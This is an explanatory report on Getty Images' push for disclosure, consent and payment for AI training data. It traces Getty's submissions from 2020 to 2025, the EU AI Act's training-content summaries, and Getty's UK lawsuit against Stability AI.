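# Getty Images on AI training data: its case for disclosure, consent and payment

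## What Getty Images has asked governments to do

Getty Images is an American company that licenses photographs, illustrations and video to businesses, publishers and broadcasters. Since January 2020 it has asked governments and international bodies to regulate training data, the images, text or other material that an AI model learns from. Getty wants AI developers to record and disclose which works they used, to get permission from the rightsholder (the person or company that owns or controls the copyright) and to pay. It has a direct commercial interest in such rules because it sells licences for AI training and its own image generators.

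Getty Images described its business in *Comments in Response to the Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the White House. The company was founded in 1995, and by March 2025 it represented more than 550,000 individual contributors, whose work it licenses, and over 300 partners such as the BBC, Bloomberg and the National Basketball Association. Its library held nearly 600 million items and grew by more than 40 million a year. About 800,000 businesses used it, and customers licensed over 95 million items a year. Getty also makes generative AI models with the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. It trains them only on its own creative library and pays contributors a continuing royalty. The company has since filed for bankruptcy in the United States, according to *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), a Slashdot report quoting Reuters.

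### How an image generator learns from pictures

An image generator is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, describes how developers set them. The weights start out random. In a popular method called diffusion, the developer takes a captioned picture, say of a brown dog on a beach, and covers it with random speckle. The network uses the speckled picture and the caption to predict the speckle. A program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions on different pictures, the network can start from pure speckle and a user's caption, and remove the speckle to produce a new picture. The comments filed for Stable Diffusion, one such generator, put its training set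 at two billion image-caption pairs.

Training produces a set of weights, which contain no list of the pictures used. A photographer who suspects that a developer used her work can prompt the generator for something close to it and compare the results. This sometimes works because models memorise some of their training images, particularly those that are unusual or occur many times in the data. But AI companies call memorisation rare and unintended, so failing to find a match is weak evidence that the developer didn't use her work.

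Knowing where a developer collected its pictures does not show which ones it used for training. The makers of LAION-5B, a public dataset of web images with captions, discarded 90% of the 50 billion pairs they started with, and several companies may train the same model in turn, each on different material. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body with its own stake in the debate, told the Office: "Only those making copies know what they are copying in the first instance."

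Getty has been unusually lucky to have its watermark as evidence. In a US lawsuit of February 2023, it alleged that a generator made by Stability AI produced pictures with distorted versions of the watermark. Such a picture is good evidence that the training data included Getty's pictures, but it cannot show which ones or how many. A separate claim in England reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

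### The legal terms

Developers have to copy works to train on them, and copyright law normally reserves copying to the rightsholder. Most of the policy dispute is about exceptions to that restriction. An opt-in rule lets a developer train on a work only if the rightsholder has agreed beforehand, while an opt-out rule lets the developer go ahead unless the rightsholder has objected.

A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission, within set limits. Professor Eleonora Rosati told a UK Parliament committee that a handful of jurisdictions had adopted such exceptions over the past ten years or so, for specific purposes or limited groups of users, and not for AI training as such. Some exceptions let rights holders opt out, as Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive does. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*,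 of March 2026, considers a similar exception and the alternative of requiring licences.

In the United States the question turns on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of the work the copier took;
- the effect on the work's market or value.

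When judges consider the purpose of a use, they also ask how "transformative" it is, meaning how far it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The defendant has the burden of proof.

### The two submissions of 2020

Getty wrote to the US Patent and Trademark Office on 10 January 2020 in response to a public request for comments on AI and intellectual property. The letter was mainly about generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated.

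When the patent office asked whether fair use and related case law dealt adequately with AI systems that take in large volumes of copyrighted material, Getty Images (2020) said they did not. It conceded that existing law could work in theory and did not need dismantling. But it wanted new legislation, partly because it feared that judges without technical expertise would otherwise make the law under pressure from rich litigants with no interest in strong copyright. It said the new rules should stop anyone from treating AI training as transformative by default, and should rule out fair use for certain commercial outputs, especially synthetic pictures that can substitute for the works in the training data.

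Getty asked for the law to require permission before a copyrighted work goes into a training dataset. It accepted that fair use could still cover some cases without payment, such as pure scientific analysis that creates no new content.

In this letter, Getty proposed that anyone who wanted copyright in an AI-made picture should have to track and disclose the works used in training. A creator without such a record would get no protection. Getty recommended record keeping as a general rule only in an attached policy paper, *Leveraging Copyright for Fair Pay, Privacy and Truth in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It added in the letter that regulators might limit the sale of synthetic work that nobody could openly link to an authorised dataset. Because the sum due for each picture would be very small, it also suggested using collecting societies, which gather fees for many rightsholders and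 share them out, to cover whatever direct licensing missed.

Getty also went well beyond record keeping, arguing that a synthetic work should count as a "derivative work" of every copyrighted work copied in the process, which would give each of those rightsholders a claim on it. That argument looks weak under US law. In discussing whether models themselves infringe, the U.S. Copyright Office cites a line of appeal court decisions that require substantial similarity to the original, so using a work to prepare a model is not enough.

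Five weeks later Getty wrote to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Much of the text is the same, but Getty Images (2020) now centred on "auditable records", meaning logs of which works a developer used in training that others can check. Getty argued that existing law might be adequate in theory for judging infringement, but that without these logs neither a photographer suing a developer nor a developer relying on a copyright exception could prove its case.

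Getty wanted even developers who were clearly covered by an exception to keep these logs, because research projects often begin as non-commercial and become commercial later. This is probably the most persuasive part of the 2020 submissions, because it does not depend on whether training infringes copyright and because developers can log data far more easily while collecting it than afterwards.

In the letter, Getty was more cautious about who should see the logs, suggesting only that the law could require their disclosure in an infringement dispute. It recommended that patent applicants disclose or describe their training data in their applications. It also wanted new copyright treaties to require record keeping, so that no country could attract developers by waiving the requirement.

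Getty supported narrow exceptions for limited non-commercial purposes. It asked that reserving rights under the EU directive not be burdensome, but it did not ask the EU to drop its opt-out.

Getty was open about what it stood to gain. In the policy paper, it said it would build a synthetic image business on its existing licensing system, and it asked policymakers for support so that its business model could continue. It also pointed out that, unlike other companies, it knew clearly what pictures it held. A duty to keep records would therefore be easy for Getty to meet and much harder for a rival that had gathered its pictures from the open web. The duty may still be sound, but Getty was not neutral in proposing it.

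### From the open letter of 2023 to the White House submission of 2025

On 9 August 2023, Getty Images and nine other organisations, including the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and the Authors Guild, published an open letter to policymakers and industry leaders. GlobeNewswire's *Leading Media Organizations Call for Global AI Policy to Protect Editorial Integrity* (2023) contains the full text, and the press contact had a Getty email address. PetaPixel's *Photo Agencies Publish Open Letter Demanding AI Copyright Protection* (2023) also names Getty as a signatory. The group asked for transparency about all training sets and for rightsholders' consent to the use of their work in training data and outputs. It also wanted media companies to be able to negotiate collectively with AI developers. Its other two requests, which have little to do with copyright, were for labels on AI-generated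 content and action against bias and misinformation.

These were a coalition's positions, and Getty's own wording differed in places. When Australia proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, Getty's regional counsel Natasha Gallace repeated most of the open letter's list. Dynamic Business' *Getty images supports Australia's proposed AI guardrails* quotes her asking for consent and payment where models "are being used commercially", a limit the letter does not include.

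Getty's position on exceptions hardened in its other statements of 2023. Its slides for a WIPO session that year, *Copyright & Generative AI*, summed up its policy as "Licensing not TDM" (text and data mining) and listed auditable records as good practice. Getty told the U.S. Copyright Office that an opt-out would go against current law. It also opposed compulsory licensing, in which the state sets the price and the rightsholder cannot refuse, arguing that a market for licensing pictures directly already existed. *Getty, Authors Guild Blast AI Cos.' Lack Of Content Licensing* (Moreno, 2023) reports that Getty rejected the developers' argument that the number of works made licensing impractical.

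On 15 March 2025 Getty responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting views for a national AI Action Plan, and announced the filing in *Safeguarding Creativity* (2025). AI companies were by then asking for exemptions from US copyright law, including what Getty called a "right to learn". Getty asked for the plan to require full transparency about training data from any provider whose models are available in the United States. It also wanted the plan to affirm that commercial use of a model is not fair use when the model's outputs compete with the training data's owners in the same market. Finally, it asked for the plan to reject blanket indemnity for AI providers, so that they keep a reason to prevent harms such as deepfake pornography, and to reject opt-out systems, which Getty called untested.

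### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Getty raises market competition in all these documents. In both 2020 and 2025, its main reason for demanding permission was that a generator trained on photographs can produce pictures that compete with them.

Getty Images' account of the law did change. In 2020 it told the patent office that existing statute and case law did not fully address AI training. In 2025 it told the White House that US copyright law was no obstacle to AI and should be protected from new exemptions. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Getty had also said in 2020 that the existing framework was workable, and by 2025 the proposals for reform were coming from those who wanted exemptions. Still, in 2025 Getty asked for more than existing law provides. A general duty to disclose training data would be new. A rule that competing commercial models can never claim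 fair use would also be new, because courts weigh all four factors in each case and the Supreme Court has warned against bright-line rules. An action plan could state the government's view on fair use, but it could not bind the courts.

Getty's 2020 proposals on disclosure mainly concerned records that developers might have to produce in a dispute, though some, such as disclosure in patent applications, would have made information public. Getty later asked for "full transparency", which is broader but vaguer. It did not specify whether developers should name every work or only their datasets, or who should receive the information. Lawmakers have to decide these points, and the EU, for example, chose a public summary.

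Getty Images' 2025 list omits several of its 2020 proposals, including collecting societies and limits on selling untraceable outputs, along with the claim that AI pictures are derivative works. Getty Images also reversed its position on opt-outs. It had asked the EU to make its opt-out system easier to use, but later asked the US government to reject the approach.

| Date | From and to | Request | Wording |
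|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Getty Images to the US Patent and Trademark Office | Permission before training | "the law should require prior authorization" |
| 10 January 2020 | Getty Images to the US Patent and Trademark Office | Limits on selling some outputs | "work that cannot be openly linked to an authorized data set" |
| 14 February 2020 | Getty Images to WIPO | Records of training data | "auditable records that track what content was used as training data" |
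| 14 February 2020 | Getty Images to WIPO | Narrow exceptions | "certain prescriptive non-commercial limited purposes" |
| 14 February 2020 | Getty Images to WIPO | Collecting societies | "to plug any gaps unable to be filled by direct licensing" |
| 9 August 2023 | Ten organisations including Getty, in GlobeNewswire, to policymakers and industry leaders | Disclosure | "Transparency as to the makeup of all training sets" |
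| 15 March 2025 | Getty Images to the White House | Disclosure | "full transparency on the training data utilized by AI model providers" |
| 15 March 2025 | Getty Images to the White House | No fair use for competing commercial models | "shall not be deemed 'fair use' under US copyright law" |
| 15 March 2025 | Getty Images to the White House | Continued liability | "Rejects blanket indemnity for AI model providers" |
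| 15 March 2025 | Getty Images to the White House | No opt-out systems | "unclear, untested and unfounded technology platforms" |

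## Disclosing what a model was trained on: the EU rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires many AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Getty had been asking governments to impose a general requirement of this kind, but the EU summaries contain much less than the "full transparency" it requested in the United States.

The duty was added late to the Act. The European Commission's original proposal contained nothing on copyright or training data (Buick, *Copyright and AI training data*, 2025), and groups representing creators pressed for rules after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Developers were also becoming more secretive. OpenAI had named the main datasets used to train its language model GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it said only that it had used a mixture of public and licensed data.

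In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring a public summary of the copyrighted material in each training set. Critics called this unworkable, because copyright arises automatically and most owners do not actively manage their works. The final Act avoids the problem by requiring a summary of all training content, whether or not copyright protects it.

### Article 53 and the template

The rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many kinds of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect opt-outs that rightsholders have made under the 2019 copyright directive.

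Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, a passage in the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. Most of the later dispute comes from the tension between those two aims.

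The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025. The level of detail in the summary depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest |
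| Works licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if the public already knows of them; otherwise a general description |
| Websites that the provider scraped | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates of collection, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
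| User data | Whether it used data from its AI model or its other services, and which services and types of content |
| Synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models | The names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type that the provider used. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers also give the total size of the training data in very broad bands, which for images are under one million, one million to one billion, and over one billion.

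Providers do not have to name individual works, because the Commission considers that this would go beyond a "summary". It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used material from a particular domain that is not on the published list.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers must publish the summary by the time they put a model on the EU market. For models already on the market when the duty took effect, they have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data.

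### The dispute over detail

On 30 July 2025 a coalition of rightsholders (2025) rejected the template, along with the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 40 signatories represent authors, performers, publishers, producers and others. They said the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was meant to protect, and called it "simply untrue" that the template would provide enough transparency about most of the copyrighted works in training data.

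The European Commission says the template carefully balances disclosure against the protection of trade secrets, and requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. The template requires little detail about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the licences, and more about public datasets, because their contents are already public.

The wording of the Act favors the Commission's case against requiring a list of every work, because Recital 107 rules out technical detail. But the Commission itself chose the 10% threshold for domain names, and it could have required the full list of domains without asking anyone to name individual works. The coalition did not specify in its statement how much detail would be enough.

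Getty was not a signatory, and it seems to have published no position of its own on Article 53 or the template. The open letter it signed in August 2023 supported "consistent global standards" for AI but did not mention the EU Act. After a ruling in its English case against Stability AI, Getty complained in general terms about "the lack of transparency requirements".

The closest thing to a Getty position comes from CEPIC, a European trade association for picture agencies and libraries. In December 2023 CEPIC (2023) welcomed the Act's transparency duties and listed Getty among its members. CEPIC signed the joint statement of July 2025 and later said the template had failed to provide "robust transparency obligations", again describing Getty as a member. CEPIC's *Member Directory* has no entry for Getty, which may belong through a national association.

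Getty does not necessarily share CEPIC's view. The directory also lists Bria, the Israeli company that supplies the model behind Getty's current image generator. Bria signed the code of practice that CEPIC and the rest of the coalition rejected.

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). MLex reports that a significant number of member states consider the Act's transparency rules insufficient (*EU countries show support for ‘additional measures’ for AI copyright licensing*). It also reports that the Commission has asked for views on "targeted" legislation covering licensing, transparency and enforcement (*EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul as creators, tech groups clash*). The template seems unchanged, since Bria was still using the July 2025 version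 in August 2026.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

Even a much more detailed template might do little for photographers. Buick argued, before the Commission published its template, that disclosure only helps people enforce existing copyright law. Where the law allows training without permission, a photographer who discovers her pictures in a dataset still has no copyright claim.

In the EU, her claim against a commercial developer usually depends on whether she opted out, and Buick finds several weaknesses in that system. There was no generally recognised standard for a machine-readable opt-out. She cannot tell from a summary that does not identify works whether the developer respected her opt-out. Copyright is territorial, so a developer that trains its model entirely in a country that permits this may infringe nobody's rights. Under the Act's preamble, the duty to have a copyright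 policy applies wherever training took place, but Buick doubts that the preamble, which is not binding, can extend EU copyright abroad.

Developers could keep detailed private records and produce them when challenged, much as Getty proposed in 2020. Buick sees a difficulty here, because the copyright directive lets developers keep the copies they make for data mining only for as long as the mining requires. This seems a stronger objection to an archive of pictures than to a log, which can identify a picture by its web address without reproducing it. Developers' reluctance to have such records exist may be a more practical obstacle. Buick cites a Washington Post investigation that found many AI companies keep none because they fear creating evidence against themselves.

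Buick expects the rules mainly to encourage licensing deals with publishers and other organisations that hold large collections. A developer with such a licence can satisfy both parts of Article 53 fairly easily. Getty holds such a collection, so it could gain from the rules even if individual photographers get little. Buick still considers disclosure necessary, but thinks governments also have to decide how far to change copyright law.

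### The first published summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed the summaries that providers had published so far. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. A wider search found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish-language project SpeakLeash and Bria. They also included a Microsoft document with a similar structure, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

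The researchers divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each answer scored 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. They left out questions that did not apply to a model. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more important questions, to produce one percentage for "transparency", which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for "usefulness", which combines accessibility and ease of understanding.

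| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

These scores measure how well each provider completed the form, not how much a rightsholder can learn from it. Bria did well partly because the template requires so little about licensed data. The researchers worked from the documents alone, so a high score does not show that a summary is true. The study covered only five documents, and Microsoft was the only one of the largest developers included, so it is weak evidence of typical practice. Its most important finding is probably that six leading developers had published no summary five months after the duty began to apply to new models.

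Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the assessments. The lab's *FIBO* (2026) gives a newer Bria summary 87.01% for transparency and 97.2% for usefulness. The summary lost points mainly because it described Bria's private datasets too briefly. It also covers FIBO Lite, the model Getty's generator is built on.

### Getty's summary and Bria's

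In a summary last updated in July 2026, Getty Images (2026) reports that its generator was trained on 479 million licensed images and up to 120 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Getty answers "no" to the questions about public datasets, scraping, user interactions with the model and synthetic data, but omits the template's question about user data from a provider's other services. It gives June 2025 as the latest date of data collection and says its model depends on another model, Bria Fibo Lite.

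Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 2 August, gives the same totals and collection date. Bria calls it version 1.0, with no earlier versions, although the company put FIBO Lite on the EU market around 1 December 2025. Going by those dates, Bria published the summary about eight months late, on the day enforcement began.

Bria discloses that it did not train all of the neural networks in FIBO Lite, which Getty leaves out of its summary. Bria took two of them from other companies and kept them "frozen", meaning that it did not change their weights. One is a text encoder, which converts the user's prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The other is a variational autoencoder, which compresses pictures into a numerical form and converts the result back into a picture.

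The text encoder is SmolLM3-3B, one of the models in the Dublin study. Hugging Face pretrained it on 11.2 trillion tokens of web, code, mathematics and reasoning data, more than 90 times the amount of text Bria reports using for its own training. The autoencoder comes from Alibaba's Wan team. Bria says its licensing programme does not cover the training data for either component, and that it "makes no representation as to its provenance".

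Bria describes this disclosure as voluntary. The template requires a provider to name another general-purpose model if the provider's own model is a modification of it, and Bria says FIBO is not a modification of one. If that reading is right, a provider can build a model partly from components trained on web data, answer "no" to the question about scraping, and not mention the components.

Getty does name both components in its model card, a technical description of the generator that it updated in April 2026. It lists them in a line about network architecture, without describing their training data. Getty Images (2026) also states there that "all training data is owned or licensed" and calls the underlying model "clean". Those claims fit the images that Bria licensed, but they are too broad for the whole generator.

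Getty's "no" to the question about synthetic data is correct because the template excludes AI-generated descriptions of images from that category. Yet much of the text used to train the model to connect words with pictures may have come from other AI models. Bria acknowledges that it used captions from third-party AI models. Fewer than 100 million of the images have long, structured captions covering details such as lighting and composition, and the rest have shorter ones. Neither company identifies the captioning models in its summary. In the model card, Getty Images also mentions a third-party captioning model, along with descriptions by its own photographers and editors.

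There are smaller inconsistencies. Getty Images says it enriched the text data to support prompts in five languages, whereas Bria says its structured captions are in English and attributes support for the other languages to the text encoder. Both summaries give June 2025 as the latest collection date, but the model card gives October 2023 as the end date of the training data. Both dates could be right if Bria acquired older pictures in 2025, or Getty may have copied the 2023 date from an earlier model's card. Getty does not explain the difference, so a photographer who uploaded her work in 2024 can't tell whether it was too recent for the training data.

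### What a photographer could find out

Getty's model card lists 18 partners besides Getty that supplied images, including Alamy, Freepik and Bridgeman Images, so a photographer who licenses her work through an agency can check whether that agency is among them. This is a wider pool than Getty described to the White House in 2025, when it said it trained its models only on its own creative library. The template does not require the names of licensors, and neither summary lists them.

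She cannot learn from any of these documents whether a particular picture of hers is among the 479 million. The Commission requires so little disclosure here because rightsholders are parties to the licences. That reason applies better to Getty than to her, since agencies often sign such licences on behalf of many photographers. She would have to rely on her agency to tell her, or notice a payment.

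Bria says it catalogues every image with a link to its origin. That sounds close to the auditable record Getty wanted in 2020, but the catalogue is not public. Rightsholders can send Bria "precise and substantiated complaints", but these are difficult to write without access to the catalogue.

If her pictures are on the open web, she would learn most from a developer that used a large public dataset. She could follow the link and search the dataset for her work, though a match would not prove that the developer kept her picture after filtering. If the developer did its own scraping, she might find a big photo-sharing site on the list of domains, but she would not know which of the site's pictures the developer took. Her own portfolio site would probably be too small to appear, and she would then depend on the developer's willingness to answer a request.

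She has most reason to ask about the autoencoder in Getty's generator, because autoencoders of this type learn from pictures or video. Hugging Face has published a summary for the text encoder, but Alibaba has published none for the autoencoder. The autoencoder comes from Wan2.2, which Bria notes was on the market before August 2025. That would give Alibaba until August 2027 to publish one.

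## Using disclosure to enforce copyright: the UK bill and the Stability AI case

Getty's main evidence that copyright is hard to enforce without disclosure is its own lawsuit in England against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty sued in January 2023 and abandoned its central claim in June 2025, near the end of the trial. After the High Court ruled on the remaining claims, Getty Images (2025) said it had spent "millions of pounds" pursuing a single developer and urged governments, including the UK's, to pass stronger transparency rules. How far the case supports that request depends on why Getty's claims failed.

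### The claim about training

Getty accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures to train the model and of producing images that reproduced its photographs. It also alleged that Stability had infringed its database right, which protects investment in a collection of material. Finally, Getty claimed that the model itself was an unlawful import and that some of the model's output carried Getty's trade marks.

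Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, describes how Stable Diffusion was trained. Every version was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which contains web addresses and captions but no pictures, so the pictures had to be downloaded before training could start. Stability said the downloading took place on rented Amazon servers outside the UK, which stored a copy of each picture and made temporary copies during training.

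The location mattered because UK copyright law covers copying in the UK. In 2023 Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim, arguing that the training happened elsewhere. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, the judge saw "strong support" for the view that no training had taken place in the UK. But the evidence had gaps and inconsistencies, and some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the UK, so she let the claim continue in case disclosure of Stability's documents showed otherwise. She indicated that Getty would need to amend its claim once it had that evidence, which Getty never fully did.

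Before the trial opened in June 2025, Getty dropped its allegation that the final training took place in the UK. According to the law firm Milbank, Stability's witnesses then testified that no training datasets had been downloaded to computers or servers in the UK. But the judge found one research scientist less than candid, and another employee accepted that his search for laptops in the UK had been flawed. Richard Vencu, a former employee who had worked on the training infrastructure, was also due to testify, but Stability decided the day before not to call him. Still, Getty had no evidence of its own that the training took place in the UK.

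In its closing submissions, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty explained why it had dropped the claim. It insisted that the copying had happened, but complained that no Stability witness could explain the training "from start to finish" and that the witnesses had offered "only evidence that these acts occurred outside the jurisdiction".

Getty dropped the claim about outputs at the same time. It said Stability had blocked the relevant prompts, so there was little more to gain from the claim. Ben Maling, a partner at the law firm EIP, suggested another reason in PetaPixel's *Getty Images Drops Main Copyright Claims Against Stability AI* (2025): Getty had probably failed to show that the outputs reproduced a substantial part of what the photographers had created. According to the lawyers Daniel and Jinks, Getty had made about 200 sample outputs using prompts that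 copied or reworked the captions on its own website. The database claim depended on the other two, so it ended with them.

In a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (16 December 2025), the judge dismissed all three claims because Getty had pursued them to closing submissions "at vast expense". She also wanted her order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them. The case therefore did not settle whether training a model in the UK on unlicensed pictures infringes copyright.

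### What the High Court decided

Getty won part of its trade mark claim. The judge found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with watermarks close enough to those of Getty or its iStock brand to infringe. She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rested on a few example images, and she could not tell how often such watermarks had appeared in real use. She found no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated such a watermark with the later models.

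Getty Images called this "a significant win" and said the ruling made the model provider, not the user, responsible for the marks. That is true of the models Stability released itself or offered through its own services. But the judge held that Stability was not liable for the first versions when users downloaded them from the pages of CompVis, the German academic group whose research Stable Diffusion is based on.

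The import claim matters more for AI policy, because Getty was trying to use it to reach a model trained outside the UK. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business can commit secondary infringement by importing or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

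Getty argued that making the model's weights had involved copying its pictures, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty therefore considered the weights an infringing copy, even though it accepted that they stored no pictures. Stability replied that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point.

The judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, but with Stability on what counts as a copy. Both sides relied on a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy during the fraction of a second that it held copied data. The judge distinguished the weights from the chip because the weights had never contained a copy. Stability's expert pointed out that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, so they could not store all the training pictures.

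This reasoning could lead to a different result if a model had memorised a work. Both sides' experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. But Getty did not allege that the model's weights contained any of its works, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorised one.

Getty also argued that the judge's reading would let developers copy works abroad and then bring the results into the UK. The judge answered that Parliament cannot have meant the rule to cover a product that is not a copy. Anyone who thinks the import rule exists to prevent such avoidance will find this the weakest part of the decision, though the words of the Act favour Stability.

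In case a higher court disagreed, the judge also made factual findings. She accepted that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counts as importing them, and that UK users may have done so millions of times. If Getty's reading is right, training abroad does not protect a developer who lets people in the UK download the model.

But Getty accepted that nobody imports anything by using Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, Stability's web service, because the model stays on servers outside the UK. So even if Getty won completely on this point, the ruling would not cover a foreign-trained model that British customers use only online.

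The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She called the point "novel and important" and thought reasonable lawyers could differ on it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 and does not seem to have ruled by early December.

### Would disclosure have helped Getty?

Getty knew a lot about the training data from the start. The published descriptions of the early models named LAION-5B, and anyone could search that dataset for links to Getty's websites. In its January 2023 letter of claim, Getty put the number of links at 12 million. Stability later admitted that one large part of the dataset included about 12.3 million Getty items. It also agreed not to contest that 17 sample works had been used to train several versions of the model.

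A public list of works would therefore have added little to the training claim, which failed because Getty could not show that anyone had copied its pictures in the UK. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI [2025] EWHC (Ch)*, also attribute the outcome mainly to jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is a weaker explanation for the import claim, which Getty lost because of how the court interpreted "infringing copy". A list of training data would not have changed that result either.

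Reliable information about where Stability trained the model might have saved Getty money. With a clear record in 2023, Getty could have dropped the claim then, instead of after two more years of preparation and most of a trial. This is an argument for disclosure, although the information would have helped Getty abandon the claim sooner rather than win it. Getty would also have needed a different kind of record from the EU's public summary, which does not cover where training took place.

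The lack of a detailed record was a more direct obstacle for Getty's contributors. Getty tried to have one photographer's company represent about 50,000 contributors who had given Getty exclusive licences. The court refused in January 2025. As Daniel and Jinks explain, it would have had to assess whether the training data included works belonging to each contributor. With a log of the kind Getty proposed in 2020, the court could have checked this quickly.

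The court also could not establish how many of Getty's pictures were used. Stability had filtered the datasets, so counting links in LAION-5B would not give the number. The judge gave little weight to Getty's count, partly because the witness who presented it had a limited understanding of how it was produced. She made no finding on the number because the remaining claims did not depend on it. A log would be much more useful in a case that reached damages.

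Some of Getty's difficulties had nothing to do with Stability's records. Getty failed to prove that it owned two of its sample works. It also needed exclusive licences to sue over work owned by the photographers, and the judge found that seven of its contributor licences were not exclusive under English law, usually because they gave rights to several companies in the Getty group at once. Proving ownership of millions of pictures would be slow and expensive even if the developer disclosed everything.

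Stability was at first unusually open about how it trained its models, but by 2023 it had stopped including this information in its descriptions of newer ones. A photographer who wanted to sue over one of those models would have no public dataset to search, so she would have to start a claim with little evidence and hope to get more through the court's disclosure process. That process helped Getty obtain internal messages from June 2022 in which Stability staff discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset".

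The case is therefore weak evidence that Getty lost because the training data was secret. It is better evidence that a claimant with less money and no watermark would lose for that reason. When Getty dropped its main claims, Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons similarly asked how smaller creators could succeed if a company of Getty's size could not.

### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

While Getty was preparing for trial, Parliament was debating whether to require disclosure. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It preferred a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, and more transparency about training data. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords and a former film director, tried to settle the matter sooner by amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill mainly about other uses of data.

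The Lords passed her first set of clauses on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126. They had three main parts:

- Ministers would have to make regulations requiring the operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law, wherever the training took place.
- Operators would have to identify their crawlers and disclose what they had collected, in enough detail for rightsholders to identify individual works.
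- The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, would enforce the rules.

The first of these dealt with the problem that ended Getty's training claim. It would probably not have saved that claim, because the regulations did not yet exist and Stability had trained the disputed models years earlier. It would have removed much of the advantage of training future models abroad, but it would have been hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the UK.

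The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the clauses. Ministers said they did not want to legislate on one part of the problem before considering the consultation responses. This argument had some force, because how much a duty to disclose helps a rightsholder depends on whether the law also permits training without a licence. Kidron's supporters answered that developers were copying works in the meantime, and that creators needed the information whatever the government decided about exceptions.

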